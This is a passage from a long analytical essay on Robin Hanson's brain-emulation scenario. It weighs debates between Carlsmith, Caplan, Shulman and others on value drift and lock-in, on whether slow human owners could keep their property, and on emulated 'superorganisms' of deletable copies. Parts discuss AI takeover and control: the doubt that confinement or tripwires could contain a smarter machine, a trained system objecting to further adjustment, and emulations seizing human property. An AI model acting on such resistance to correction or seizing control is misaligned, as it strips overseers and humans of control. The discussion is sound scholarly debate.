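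More intelligent successors would not necessarily come to share her opinions either. Muehlhauser and Salamon hold that a mind can use intelligence to pursue any goal, and that it has a reason to keep whatever goal it starts with, because it would be less likely to achieve that goal if it changed to another. Almost any goal also gives it a reason to acquire resources. A machine could therefore destroy what people value without disliking them, by using the same materials for something else.

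Proponents of this view doubt that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves from outside. Confining it, or fitting it with tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves, would require people to outwit it. Even if that worked, another team might soon build a machine with weaker safeguards. Proponents want safety research to stay ahead of research on making these machines more capable, because people may not get a second chance.

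Hanson had already called such worries ordinary conflict between generations, in a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Muehlhauser and Salamon answer in a footnote that earlier conflicts did not threaten the whole human species with extinction. This is a good answer for machines that share nothing with us, but it applies less clearly to emulations. A world of scanned people would preserve much of humanity even if every biological human died, though that would be little comfort to the biological humans.

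Emulations also differ from designed machines in how their values might go wrong. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede that early emulations may have a weaker drive to preserve their goals. They might start with values the official likes and gradually lose them, whereas a designed machine might defend bad initial values forever. Choosing good values at the start would be enough only if something kept them in place.

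### Whether drift is a reason for more control

Hanson replies that human values would drift a long way even without machines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, accepts this for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion. If human values would drift until our descendants made a world we would find worthless, even after we fully understood it and thought carefully about it, then anyone who wants the future to be worth something would have a reason to influence human descendants as well as artificial ones.

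Hanson finds that conclusion too sweeping. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* he says the usual arguments for fearing artificial minds prove far too much, because they would also be reasons to fear any descendants whom training or natural selection had changed. But Carlsmith argues only that people should want more influence if drift would be ruinous. He also suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much the ancient Greeks would hate the modern world after thinking about it.

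Hanson likes to ask whether we are glad the Greeks did not make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we had not interfered. He would instead ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad they had left us alone.

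His example is Aristotle, who thought that some people were slaves by nature. If someone could have talked Aristotle out of this, preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. Securing values could therefore still allow any change of opinion that the people who held the old opinion would accept after hearing the case for it.

This does not fully answer Hanson, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. If he is right, Aristotle might have heard the whole case against slavery and still rejected it. But in that case, as Carlsmith points out, Hanson is telling us to copy the restraint of people who would have regretted their restraint.

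The official could put her voting rule to the same test. Under one vote per emulation, a rich candidate could make ten thousand copies of herself before polling day. The official might then decide that she had valued equal votes only because they stopped anyone buying extra influence, which they did well enough when people could not be copied. In the debates Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja Grace makes a similar distinction about food. She enjoys broccoli and would not mind coming to enjoy something else, but she does not want to stop caring about having food she likes.

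Speed-weighted voting might still fail the official's test because it gives more votes to whoever can afford to run faster. She could fully understand the emulations' reasons and still think they had given up what mattered.

### Sally and Bill

Hanson sometimes describes control over future values as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. You push the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. You have not brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

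Breaking into Sally's house and altering her brain would be different, because she would already have wishes of her own. Much of what people do to influence distant generations is more like the boulder case than the break-in, since it affects who will be born.

Choosing a new mind's values is different from changing an existing mind's values, but the distinction does not excuse everything. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith says that developers now train artificial minds by repeatedly adjusting a system that already exists. At some point the system might become a mind that objects to the next adjustment, and the developers would then be changing an existing mind against its will. He also imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None of the copies would have been brainwashed, but this would still look a lot like tyranny. Emulation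 would let a dictator make such copies with only a scanner and enough hardware.

### The charge of "value totalitarianism"

In his 2012 comment, Hanson calls people who want to secure values in advance "value totalitarians". He defines political totalitarians as central powers that try to prevent unwanted political change by controlling social institutions in detail. Value totalitarians do the same to prevent unwanted changes in values. Both will sacrifice growth to keep control.

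He doubts that the plan could work. Designers would have to be able to read and set the goals of the first capable machines. Either every team building them would also have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would have to have good values and stop all the others. He is wary of the concentrated power this would take. He says that people teach their children values, but most find it revolting when someone indoctrinates a child so thoroughly that she can no longer question what she has learned.

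Rob Bensinger replies that we cannot avoid choosing. If one design would produce a machine friendly to humans and another an unfriendly one, you could accuse whoever picks either design of brainwashing that machine or of cruelly preventing the other from existing. The unfriendly design would probably be easier to build, but Bensinger does not think that makes choosing it any more innocent.

Carlsmith adds that shaping a person's values in advance need not make that person less free. He is answering C. S. Lewis, who feared in *The Abolition of Man* that one generation would gain the power to fix the values of all later ones and leave them weaker. If you create Bill because you predict he will use a powerful machine to make people happy, he is still acting for his own reasons when he does so, and nobody is forcing him. The alternative is to leave his values to chance or to other people's choices,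 and Carlsmith sees no reason why either should always be better.

I find this distinction persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not touch Hanson's worry about power.

Bensinger and Carlsmith both defend choosing values, whereas Hanson also asks who would choose and how they would stop everyone else. Muehlhauser and Salamon partly confirm his reading by saying that a friendly machine with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from making unsafe machines. "Totalitarian" is too strong a word for people who want to rule out disaster and leave most values alone, but they would still need worldwide enforcement.

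How much enforcement is needed depends on how exact the values have to be. In a later essay, Carlsmith says the discomfort Hanson points to should deepen for people who think value is fragile. Somebody has to control the future very precisely if slightly wrong goals would ruin nearly everything, but much looser control would do if decent people with ordinary disagreements would make a good future. Hanson admits that value totalitarianism deserves a place among the possible responses.

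### Choosing whom to scan

A commenter on Bensinger's repost says that Hanson misread Muehlhauser and Salamon, and that they were worried about machines loosely inspired by brains, not literal emulations. The published chapter supports Hanson's reading, because it includes whole brain emulations among the minds that may lack a clear "slot" for specifying goals. With emulations, though, people could get the values they want without a slot by scanning someone who already has them.

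Left to themselves, employers would copy the people who did the best work. Muehlhauser and Salamon point out that if one digital worker becomes 10 per cent better at earning money than the rest, its owner can replace all the others with copies of it. If the best contract lawyer thought voting was a waste of time, the lawyer's copies could make that opinion common in the emulated cities within weeks, without anyone arguing for it.

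A government that wanted to prevent this could choose people for their character, draw names by lottery, or require each trade to use copies of many different people. Requiring many different people might also make it harder for emulations to combine against humans. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, defending Hanson, observes that clever people have never ganged up on everyone else, because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as a group. Copies of one person could gang up much more easily. Muehlhauser and Salamon say that a "copy clan" with shared goals would avoid some of the problems people have working together.

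Carlsmith's boulder is an imperfect guide to this choice, because the candidates for scanning already exist. Suppose the official has one colleague, Sally, who thinks experts should have more votes, and another, Bill, who believes in equal votes. If a panel scans Bill and turns Sally away, it has not altered her mind, but she can complain that it has excluded people like her from the society that will soon run the world. Her complaint resembles that of someone who has lost the vote, and the panel would owe her a fair procedure. Lewis warned of "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men", and Hanson expects roughly a few hundred originals.

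The terms of scanning matter too. Carlsmith thinks parents cannot avoid shaping a small child, who does not yet have settled values for them to respect, but an emulation of an adult has such values from the start. If emulators then adjusted it and this changed what it cared about, that would be much closer to altering Sally than to creating Bill. Carlsmith gives weight to whether someone consents, understands what is happening and can refuse, and he thinks offering a person an argument is very different from adjusting her neurons. The consent of the person scanned might not be enough, since she would not have to live with the result.

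Carlsmith does allow force in extreme cases. He would permit a dart that makes its target permanently kind if it were the only way to stop a Nazi from killing five children, but not against a law-abiding neighbour who likes to stack boxes of paperclips in her garden. By the same reasoning, humans might insist that emulations never kill or rob them, but let the emulations choose their own voting system. Those terms would protect the official's life, but not the cause she devoted it to.

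### Correcting a mistake at human speed

People would probably get something wrong however carefully they chose their successors' values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if artificial intelligence packed a century of technological progress into a few years, people would face important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. In Hanson's scenario, humans would have even less time, while the emulated minds they were trying to correct would have far more.

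Suppose humans take three months to notice a fault in the emulations' values and agree on a remedy, which would be quick for a government. At 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would live through 250 years in that time. That is more than eight 30-year generations, so the fault would be an old custom to the emulations then in charge. Their economy, doubling monthly, would be eight times larger. (These figures are calculated from Hanson's estimates.)

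The delay would also change the ethics of correcting a mistake. Before the handover, humans could choose Bill over Sally without altering anyone's mind. Three months later, the cities would be full of Sallys with settled views and good reason to resist. Humans might no longer be able to change those views, and even if they could, Hanson and Carlsmith both find that kind of change disturbing.

A slower handover would help. If emulations ran at only ten times human speed for the first ten years, they would live through a century, and a three-month delay would last two and a half years for them. The official could watch one full century-long career before anyone allowed a higher speed. But emulations in a city that broke the limit and ran them at 1,000 times human speed would live through a century in 37 days, so every city would have a strong reason to cheat. Enforcing the limit would take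 much the same concentrated power that Hanson fears.

Humans could instead ask trusted emulations to keep watch at full speed. These overseers could notice and respond to a fault within minutes of ordinary time. But their century-long careers would end after 37 days, and the official would then have to trust the replacements they had chosen.

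## The view that displaced humans can live as owners

If the election official needed nothing from the emulations except her house and her income, she would not have to trust overseers she cannot keep up with. Hanson thinks people should aim for something like this. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines that you must leave your country and choose another to retire in. You would look for people you know and like, low prices, and safety from thieves, and would hardly consider how the natives answer survey questions about their values. You would have few skills to sell, so you would mostly need your new neighbours to respect your property.

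He makes an exception for voting. If a democracy admits a great many newcomers, such as billions of emulations, you might reasonably worry that they will overturn the laws under which you prosper.

### Why emulations might leave human property alone

Humans would start the emulation era owning its land, shares, bonds and patents. To judge whether humans could keep this property, Hanson asks in *The Age of Em* why people today don't kill their retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone relies on, and most people have friends or relatives among the retired. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that the same considerations would protect humans.

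Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, because workers today expect to retire but no emulation expects to become a biological human. Emulations do expect to retire to slower speeds, though, and would then depend on savings and contracts just as the official does. If a city could confiscate slow owners' property, every working emulation would have reason to fear for its own retirement. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, counts these slow retirees as allies who would help humans keep the emulated society stable.

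This protection works only if humans and emulations use the same banks, courts and kinds of contract. A government that kept human property on a separate register could seize all of it without touching any emulation's pension. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes enforcing retirement and bequest contracts strictly and for everyone, until breaking one seems to endanger contracts in general. He adds that older generations could use such contracts to pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. The official could leave money to any emulated town that keeps giving each resident one vote.

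Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related case in the *Virginia Law Review* for giving artificial intelligences the right to make contracts, own property and bring claims for injury. Humans and machines could then make many small trades that benefit both, and whichever side attacked the other would lose the gains from future trades. The argument works best for people who still have something to sell. A retired human has only what she already owns, and someone strong enough could take that without paying.

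*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post about Hanson's claim, suggests that, at first glance, a creature able to take a human's property would do so whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the human might produce with it. Retired humans would produce very little, so their safety would depend almost entirely on the cost of stealing. In Hanson's account, that cost is large because it includes the damage to everyone else's contracts.

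### Humans as shareholders

Bryan Caplan doesn't see why Hanson calls such people marginal. In his Econlib review of the book, he imagines foragers and subsistence farmers owning 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. He argues that nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ran a company, because they would be fabulously rich and "ultimately in charge", and that humans in Hanson's scenario would be in the same position. In a later Econlib post, he asks whether anyone should feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't personally assemble cars.

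Hanson partly agrees, writing in *Caplan on Age of Em* that humans could "for a while" own most of the emulated world and direct the use of its spare resources. But in the comments under Caplan's review, he asks a reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today.

Majority shareholders can at least replace a board that displeases them, but only if they keep their majority and notice in time what the board is doing.

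Keeping a majority would be harder than getting rich. Suppose that the economy doubles every month, that the official's portfolio doubles with it, and that she spends 10 per cent of her wealth each month. (The spending rate is chosen purely for illustration.) Her wealth then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a month. After a year:

- her wealth is 1.8¹² ≈ 1,157 times what it was
- the economy is 2¹² = 4,096 times what it was
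- her share of the economy is 0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent of what it was

After two years she is about 1.3 million times richer, and her share has fallen to 8 per cent of what it was.

More generally, let *s* be the fraction of her wealth she spends each month, *R* the factor by which her investments grow, and *g* the factor by which the economy grows. After *n* months her share has changed by a factor of

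[(1 − *s*)*R*/*g*]ⁿ

Hanson notes in *Human Legacies* that investments have grown faster than the economy through most of history, so people who saved could have a larger share of influence over the future than over the present. The official could benefit from this too, but at her rate of spending she would need a return of 122 per cent a month to keep her share from shrinking. Spending less would be easier. If she kept spending the same sum as in the first month, her share would level off at 80 per cent of its starting value, because that sum would soon be trivial compared with her fortune.

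Humans' combined share of ownership falls only if somebody else acquires assets, and Hanson expects emulations to do so. He thinks that all the copies of one original person, which he calls a clan, could hold large financial stakes in the firms where they work. If every human spent as the official does, and clans that reinvested everything gained whatever share the humans lost, humans would lose their majority in the seventh month. By then, Caplan's shareholders would have been in charge for a little under 600 years of the emulations' subjective time.

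Most of what the official wants depends on how much money she has, not on how much others have. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson makes an exception for goods in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view, because richer people can outbid poorer ones for them. Political influence is also in limited supply. Suppose the price of advertising in an emulated city's elections rose as fast as the economy. Someone who could once have bought all the advertising could afford only 28 per cent of it a year later, despite being 1,157 times richer.

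### What slowness costs an owner

Money would buy the official less respect than it does now. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that emulations would look down on humans, and on styles and habits they associated with humans, because humans would be worse at most jobs. Slowness would also mark low status. Faster emulations would tend to be the bosses and host the meetings, while slow ones would seem closer to death, since a war or collapse could end their lives after little subjective time. If the official paid for a campaign for equal votes, emulations might see it as a retirees' hobby and like the idea less.

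Hanson thinks emulations might respect a few slow emulations more than other slow minds and trust them to manage capital for long-term returns, because they take a longer and broader view. A patient human investor could perhaps earn some of the same respect, though Hanson doesn't say so.

She would also get her news late. If she reads a report ten minutes after it appears, emulations running at *k* = 1,000 have had a week to trade on it and argue about it. By the time she has thought about a proposal for a week, they have lived through 19 years, and the economy has grown by 17 per cent. At an annual shareholders' meeting, she could judge the directors only once every thousand subjective years, usually long after those who made a decision she disliked had retired.

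Owners who insisted on being consulted would fall behind those who didn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and machines before they compete with machines alone. Such teams might win because they were more efficient, even when their work no longer reflected human values. Something similar could happen to capital owned by humans. Suppose one owner lets her fast managers invest as they see fit, while another takes a week to approve each investment. The first will probably grow richer. After a year or two, people who had stopped supervising their money would hold most of the wealth that humans still owned.

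### Votes, delegates and copies

The official might hope to make up for her slowness with votes. *Ideas wanted*, a call for suggestions by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks what should happen to "one person, one vote" when a person can be copied repeatedly. The rule's effect on humans depends on how many copies there are.

Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 10 billion emulations, all running at *k* = 1,000. Humans have 44 per cent of the votes if everyone gets one vote, and 0.08 per cent if votes are weighted by speed. With a trillion emulations, those shares fall to 0.8 per cent and 0.0008 per cent. If the number of emulations doubled every month, it would reach a trillion in about seven months. The official's favourite rule would therefore protect humans for less than a year, after which they would have almost no say under either system.

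Humans would keep much more voting power if votes were weighted by share ownership. If they had started with all the shares and spent as the official does, they would still have 28 per cent of the votes after a year. But the official would have to defend a rule she has spent her career opposing.

She could also hire an emulation to act for her at full speed, and could easily afford one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book for his blog, Slate Star Codex, describes Hanson's humans as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who might spend on a cheeseburger what would keep thousands of emulations in luxury for life. But she would have difficulty telling the emulation what to do. If she took thirty seconds to answer a question, it would wait more than eight hours by its own clock. Consulting her once a day would take up its whole working day, so it would have to work from standing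 instructions and its own judgement.

Hanson's clans might make the official's delegate more trustworthy. He expects each clan to be legally liable for what its members do and to police them to protect its reputation, so she could sue many people if her delegate cheated her. She could also save a copy of the delegate on the day she briefed it and start a fresh one from that copy every week. Each new delegate would remember her instructions as if she had just given them, but it would understand the city less well than one that had kept running, because it would have missed everything since the briefing. After one week, that would be 19 years of politics.

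*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge, but it warns that formal authority can outlast effective influence. For example, an official could dismiss her emulated delegate at any time, but she could not undo the compromises it had made on her behalf over a few months, which the delegate had experienced as two hundred years.

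She might instead have her own brain scanned. In *Human Legacies*, Hanson says that people can hope to greatly influence the emulations made from them, and that their parents and grandparents can hope for some influence too. He compares this to having children, which he considers the most reliable way living things have found to influence the distant future.

Few people could support an emulated copy of themselves through the copy's own work, since employers would mostly want copies of the best few hundred humans. A county election official is unlikely to be one of them, so she would have to support her copy out of her investments. The copy could then spend its days campaigning for equal votes. But it would live through a century in 37 days, while the official aged at the ordinary rate. After fifty years among people who found equal votes absurd, which would be less than three weeks for the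 official, the copy might come to agree with them. The official would have no more right to overrule it than a mother has to overrule a grown daughter.

### The risk of seizure

All this assumes she keeps her property. Caplan's most serious objection is that many generations of emulations would have a chance to take it. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, he says, the risk would be about 40 per cent per human year.

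To reach 40 per cent, he needs about a hundred generations a year, three times as many as Hanson's typical speed allows. With the 33 a year that fit at *k* = 1,000, the same risk per generation gives lower figures at first:

| Objective time | Generations | Chance of at least one seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 | 15% |
| 2 years | 67 | 28% |
| 10 years | 333 | 81% |
| 40 years | 1,333 | 99.9% |

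The correction helps the official for a year or two, but she would almost certainly lose everything if the emulations kept running at that speed for the rest of her life.

Caplan chose 0.5 per cent only as an illustration, and he uses the same risk for every generation, as the table does. He expects the risk to rise. In his summary for Econlib, he says that emulations with human psychology would develop a separate identity and separate friendships within a few generations, while humans would have become "true rentiers" who contributed nothing. Hanson's argument about contracts suggests that the risk would fall, because each generation that honoured old contracts would make the next more reluctant to break them. Whether the risk rises or falls matters much more than where it starts. If it started at 0.5 per cent and halved with every generation, the total would never exceed 1 per cent.

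Caplan himself isn't worried, because he thinks employers would copy humble, obedient workaholics who would never threaten anyone. But he argues that if emulations are enough like us to have clans, religions and love affairs, as Hanson expects, they are also enough like us to rob people they despise. Hanson replies that somewhat more submissive workers would still be recognisably human, just as today's employees are, even though today's employees accept more ranking and open domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. He doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He says he never offered as much reassurance as Caplan wants, since "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he can say little about what happens to humans after the first year or two.

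By 2023 he was less hopeful. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that a peaceful retirement was far from assured in a world that goes through as much cultural change in a decade as we would see in a thousand years at current rates. Values would change even faster in his emulation era, whether they keep pace with economic growth or with subjective time. But he thinks a whole society of successors would be more likely to respect old property rights than a single machine that had seized power. A commenter on *Prefer Law To Values* likewise says shared law would protect people only if it also stopped anyone from centralising power.

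Alexander mostly accepts the case for human survival. He repeats Hanson's hope that rich emulations would oppose confiscation for fear of being next, and adds that slow retirees might win disproportionate political power, as older Americans have through their lobby, AARP. But he fears that the economy could gradually stop needing human owners, even if nobody steals from them. In his example, a battery company replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm, and its chief executive with a better algorithm. Banks that exist only to grow replace its human shareholders, and its customers are other companies of the same kind. Even so, he thinks humans could live alongside such an economy "at least for a while" in something like Amish enclaves, supported by their investments. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson welcomes the review and again declines to offer long-term assurances.

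Emulations could also ruin the official without breaking any contract or invalidating any title deed. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines machines that want to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. A hundred trillion of them vote to do it, and they offer to subsidise everyone now alive who needs oxygen and charge newcomers the market price. The commenter asks on what basis ten billion humans could object. The commenter also suggests that hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth, though it would hurt people who held cash and bonds far more than people who held land and shares.

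Land would become more tempting as the cities grew. Hanson says in *Human Legacies* that emulations could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not care enough to bother, except to secure energy, raw materials and cooling. In his MIT interview he says they would leave it to humans "at least for a while". That could be a short time if their output doubled every month. If emulated cities began with one square kilometre and spread in proportion to output, they would cover nearly 17 million square kilometres after two years, about the area of Russia. Hanson expects the cities to be tall and dense, so they would probably need less land, but somebody might still want the land under the official's house for a cooling plant.

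### Whether ownership needs political power

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the deeper difficulty that the official depends on a state to enforce her claim to her shares. A government that no longer needs her work, taxes or consent has less reason to side with her against a powerful emulated firm. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans would become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

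*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests starting from what humans want to keep doing, since they might keep control of the things they care about without controlling the machines. It also describes Bales's (2024) distinction between domination, where machines exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Hanson's owners would be disenfranchised but, for now, neither dominated nor incapacitated. If the official cared only about her garden and her grandchildren, that might be enough. But she also cares about how the new society chooses its rulers, and she has lost control of that, however well she lives.

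*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax the new wealth and give some of it to people who lost their jobs. The tax might deter machines from work less than it deters people, because machines may have no clear sense of leisure. This is a fair reply for machines that cannot vote, but a much weaker one for emulations, who would remember having been citizens and would soon outnumber everyone else. The tax argument is also weaker for emulations, because they enjoy leisure and their wages would barely cover their upkeep. Governments would have little to tax except capital, so much of the money for poor humans would have to come from rich ones.

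Another reply is that progress might not continue smoothly for so long. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues among others, says that accounts of gradual disempowerment share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. Hanson's scenario also assumes this, for a year or two. An interruption might give humans time to catch up, but it might also be a war between emulated cities. Hanson considers wars and revolutions the main long-run danger to humans.

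### Chantries and colleges

English chantries were similar to the bequests that Hanson recommends. A chantry was an endowment, usually of land, whose income paid priests to say mass for the founder's soul. Founders were paying people not yet born to stay loyal to them, and some chantries kept the masses going for two centuries or more. Emulations running at *k* = 1,000 would experience two centuries in 73 days.

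The Protestant government of Edward VI believed that masses did nothing for the dead. Under the Chantries Act of 1547, the Crown took the property of more than two thousand chantries and similar foundations, pensioned off the priests, and sold much of the land.

On Hanson's account, a seizure like this should have frightened other owners into resisting it. The Members of Parliament for Coventry and King's Lynn did object to losing their towns' guild lands, but the government won them over by promising to give those lands back. Landowners in general kept trusting the courts, and those who bought church land gained a strong interest in defending the sale. When Mary I returned the country to the Catholic Church a few years later, Parliament let the buyers keep their land. The law of property survived even though owners whose purposes had gone out of favour lost everything.

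The same Act spared the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, along with Eton and Winchester. They were also old religious foundations with much land, but they educated the clergy and administrators the new regime needed. Some still own land they held then. The official's position looks more like a chantry's than a college's, because the official teaches nobody and has opinions that seem quaint.

Unlike the founders of chantries, she is alive and can hire lawyers, but how much this helps depends on how fast the emulations run. The session of Parliament that passed the Act lasted about seven weeks. An emulated parliament running at *k* = 1,000 would finish one that long in a little over an hour, so her lawyers would have to be emulations too, acting on instructions she had given them beforehand.

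### What would settle the dispute

One case cannot show how often such things happen. A better test would follow many groups of owners who were rich, idle and politically weak, such as absentee landlords, religious foundations and foreign investors, and count how many lost their property in each generation. It would also record whether they used the same banks and courts as the people in power. If those who did were no safer than those who didn't, Hanson's main reason for hope would look doubtful.

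The risk of losing her property in each generation would have to be very low to comfort the official. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping it through a two-year era of 67 generations, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 630. For forty years at the same speed, it would have to be below about 1 in 12,700. Those forty years would contain 40,000 subjective years, and written records of property go back only about five thousand. History could therefore show that the risk is too high, but it could not show directly that it is low enough for the longer period.

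Historians could also check whether seizures become more common as generations pass or with economic upheaval. A risk of 0.5 per cent per doubling of the economy would add up to 11 per cent over a two-year era with 24 doublings, while a risk of 0.5 per cent per generation would add up to 28 per cent. Caplan counts generations, but Hanson's view that values follow growth gives some reason to count doublings.

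Some evidence would arrive only with the first emulations. People could check whether the pension funds of working emulations held the same assets, under the same law, as the portfolios of retired humans. They could also give a delegate money and instructions, run it at full speed for 37 days, and see what it had done with them after a subjective century. These results would probably come too late to stop the same experiment everywhere else.

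Such evidence could not settle how much the official's safety ought to count. Caplan once asked Hanson to score possible futures from 0 to 10, and Econlib published the answers. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches emulation, and 4.9 to one that reaches emulation but in which biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the scale covers the whole future, but someone who expects to be retired when the extinction happens may want an adviser who would deduct more for it.

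## The view that the old would hold on

The figure of 67 generations in a two-year emulation era depends on each generation of emulated officials replacing the last. Death eventually removes human officials from their posts, but emulations have no bodies to wear out, and Hanson thinks they could live as long as their civilisation lasts. Long-lived emulations might keep their posts and opinions, and the turnover described so far might never happen.

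Suppose an emulated judge with a lifetime appointment serves for 300 subjective years. At 1,000 times human speed, this takes less than four months of objective time, while ten 30-year generations of younger lawyers wait for his seat. He has several careers' worth of experience and has helped choose most of his colleagues. If he invested savings when he took the seat, and they grew as fast as an economy doubling every month, they are now worth about twelve times as much.

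To the younger lawyers, the judge seems immovable. But six or seven such judges could serve in succession during a two-year era, so the election official would still see the seat change hands about every four months. Long life alone would slow turnover considerably but not stop it.

### Starting the same mind again

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) describes a way to stop an emulated mind's values from changing at all. An institution saves the complete state of a mind, including its motives and loyalties. It tests copies of that mind in staged situations and inspects their software to find out what they really care about. If it trusts the result, it keeps the saved state as a master and makes as many working copies as it needs. It deletes each copy after a short period of work, before experience can change the copy's values, and starts a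 fresh one from the master.

If each copy worked for a subjective month, its shift would last about 44 minutes of objective time. A two-year era would contain 24,000 such shifts. The copy working the last of them would remember none of the others, and would have the same opinions it had on the day somebody saved it.

This requires minds that agree to their own deletion. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection to some future person, rather than being that person. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards saying that you would survive a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer leaned towards saying that you would die. Shulman concedes that the question was about a person's own successor, whereas a deleted copy leaves behind only "siblings" made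 from the same master. But a copy could accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Emulators would need to find only a few people who felt this way, since they could copy those people and ignore everyone else.

Hanson doesn't dispute that such people exist. In his scenario, most emulations at any moment are "spurs", copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. He expects them to see ending as a choice about whether to remember those hours.

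A bigger difficulty is that the master goes out of date, just as a saved copy of the official's delegate would. Somebody has to train a copy in the latest laws, test its loyalty again and save it as the new master. Its values can change slightly each time. An institution that did this every subjective decade would make 200 updates in two years. If, for illustration, each update preserved 99.9 per cent of the previous master's values, 82 per cent of the original values would be left, compared with only 13 per cent if each update preserved 99 per cent.

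The institution could limit this slippage by waking the first master and asking it to examine the latest one. Unlike the people who wrote old constitutions, an emulated founder could come back and object to how his principles were being interpreted. But after a thousand years he might find it hard to tell a betrayal of those principles from a sensible response to conditions he had never seen.

### Whether copies would band together

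Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for aims they all share. He thinks competition would favour such groups, whether or not anyone set out to preserve their values.

Much of a superorganism's advantage is in productivity. People work far better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when she was at her best, and start a copy from that moment for every short job. Shulman guesses that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. The superorganism could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best result as a template and delete the rest. Workers who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape both arrangements.

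With wages near subsistence, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid independent workers for the computers they need to exist. A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts the ban would last if a rival state allowed them and its economy doubled every few weeks.

He also gives the example of a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. Self-interested people would be appalled by those odds. A superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion on a large scale, as long as its saved copies survived and it captured enough to build new hardware.

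In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman allows. Suppose one copy of a worker learns contract law and another learns to run a power station. There may be no easy way to merge their skills into one mind, so a superorganism that starts everyone from one master would have to choose between them or use a generalist who is worse at each job than the specialist. It would innovate less as a result. Selecting hard for loyalty might also reduce other abilities, perhaps mental agility, because evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams.

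Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the same benefits from property, contracts and trade. Someone could agree before being copied that the copy will have certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay its way. That takes some peaceful acceptance, but much less than devotion to a shared cause would. He observes that values are more uniform within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. Successful systems often enforce loyalty on a small scale but seldom on a large one. He allows that workers copied from the same intensively trained person would find it a bit easier to cooperate, so organisations might grow somewhat larger than they are now.

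This is a good reply to the idea that market competition would end with one superorganism running the world. It is less reassuring about a government willing to pay for obedient police, because such a force would not need to innovate much and its rulers might prefer that it didn't.

### Institutions with permanent staff

Shulman imagines a state that staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one trusted mind, perhaps one for every other resident. He says the state could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". If the copied mind shared the election official's belief in equal votes, the state might enforce her rule more thoroughly than she would want.

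Rival states could extend the arrangement to one another. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would look for treaty violations everywhere. The teams could send only short, public messages, so that no one could hide a code in them, and any member could raise the alarm. Afterwards the inspectors would be reset to versions saved before the inspection, so they would forget any secrets they had seen. If enough states joined, they would in effect form a single world authority, which Shulman, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls a singleton.

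Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman later made a more general case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), where AGI means artificial minds about as capable as people. They argue that such minds would make it possible to preserve a detailed account of almost any set of values without loss, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and enable it to defend itself. They claim that this would be feasible, without saying that anyone is likely to do it or should.

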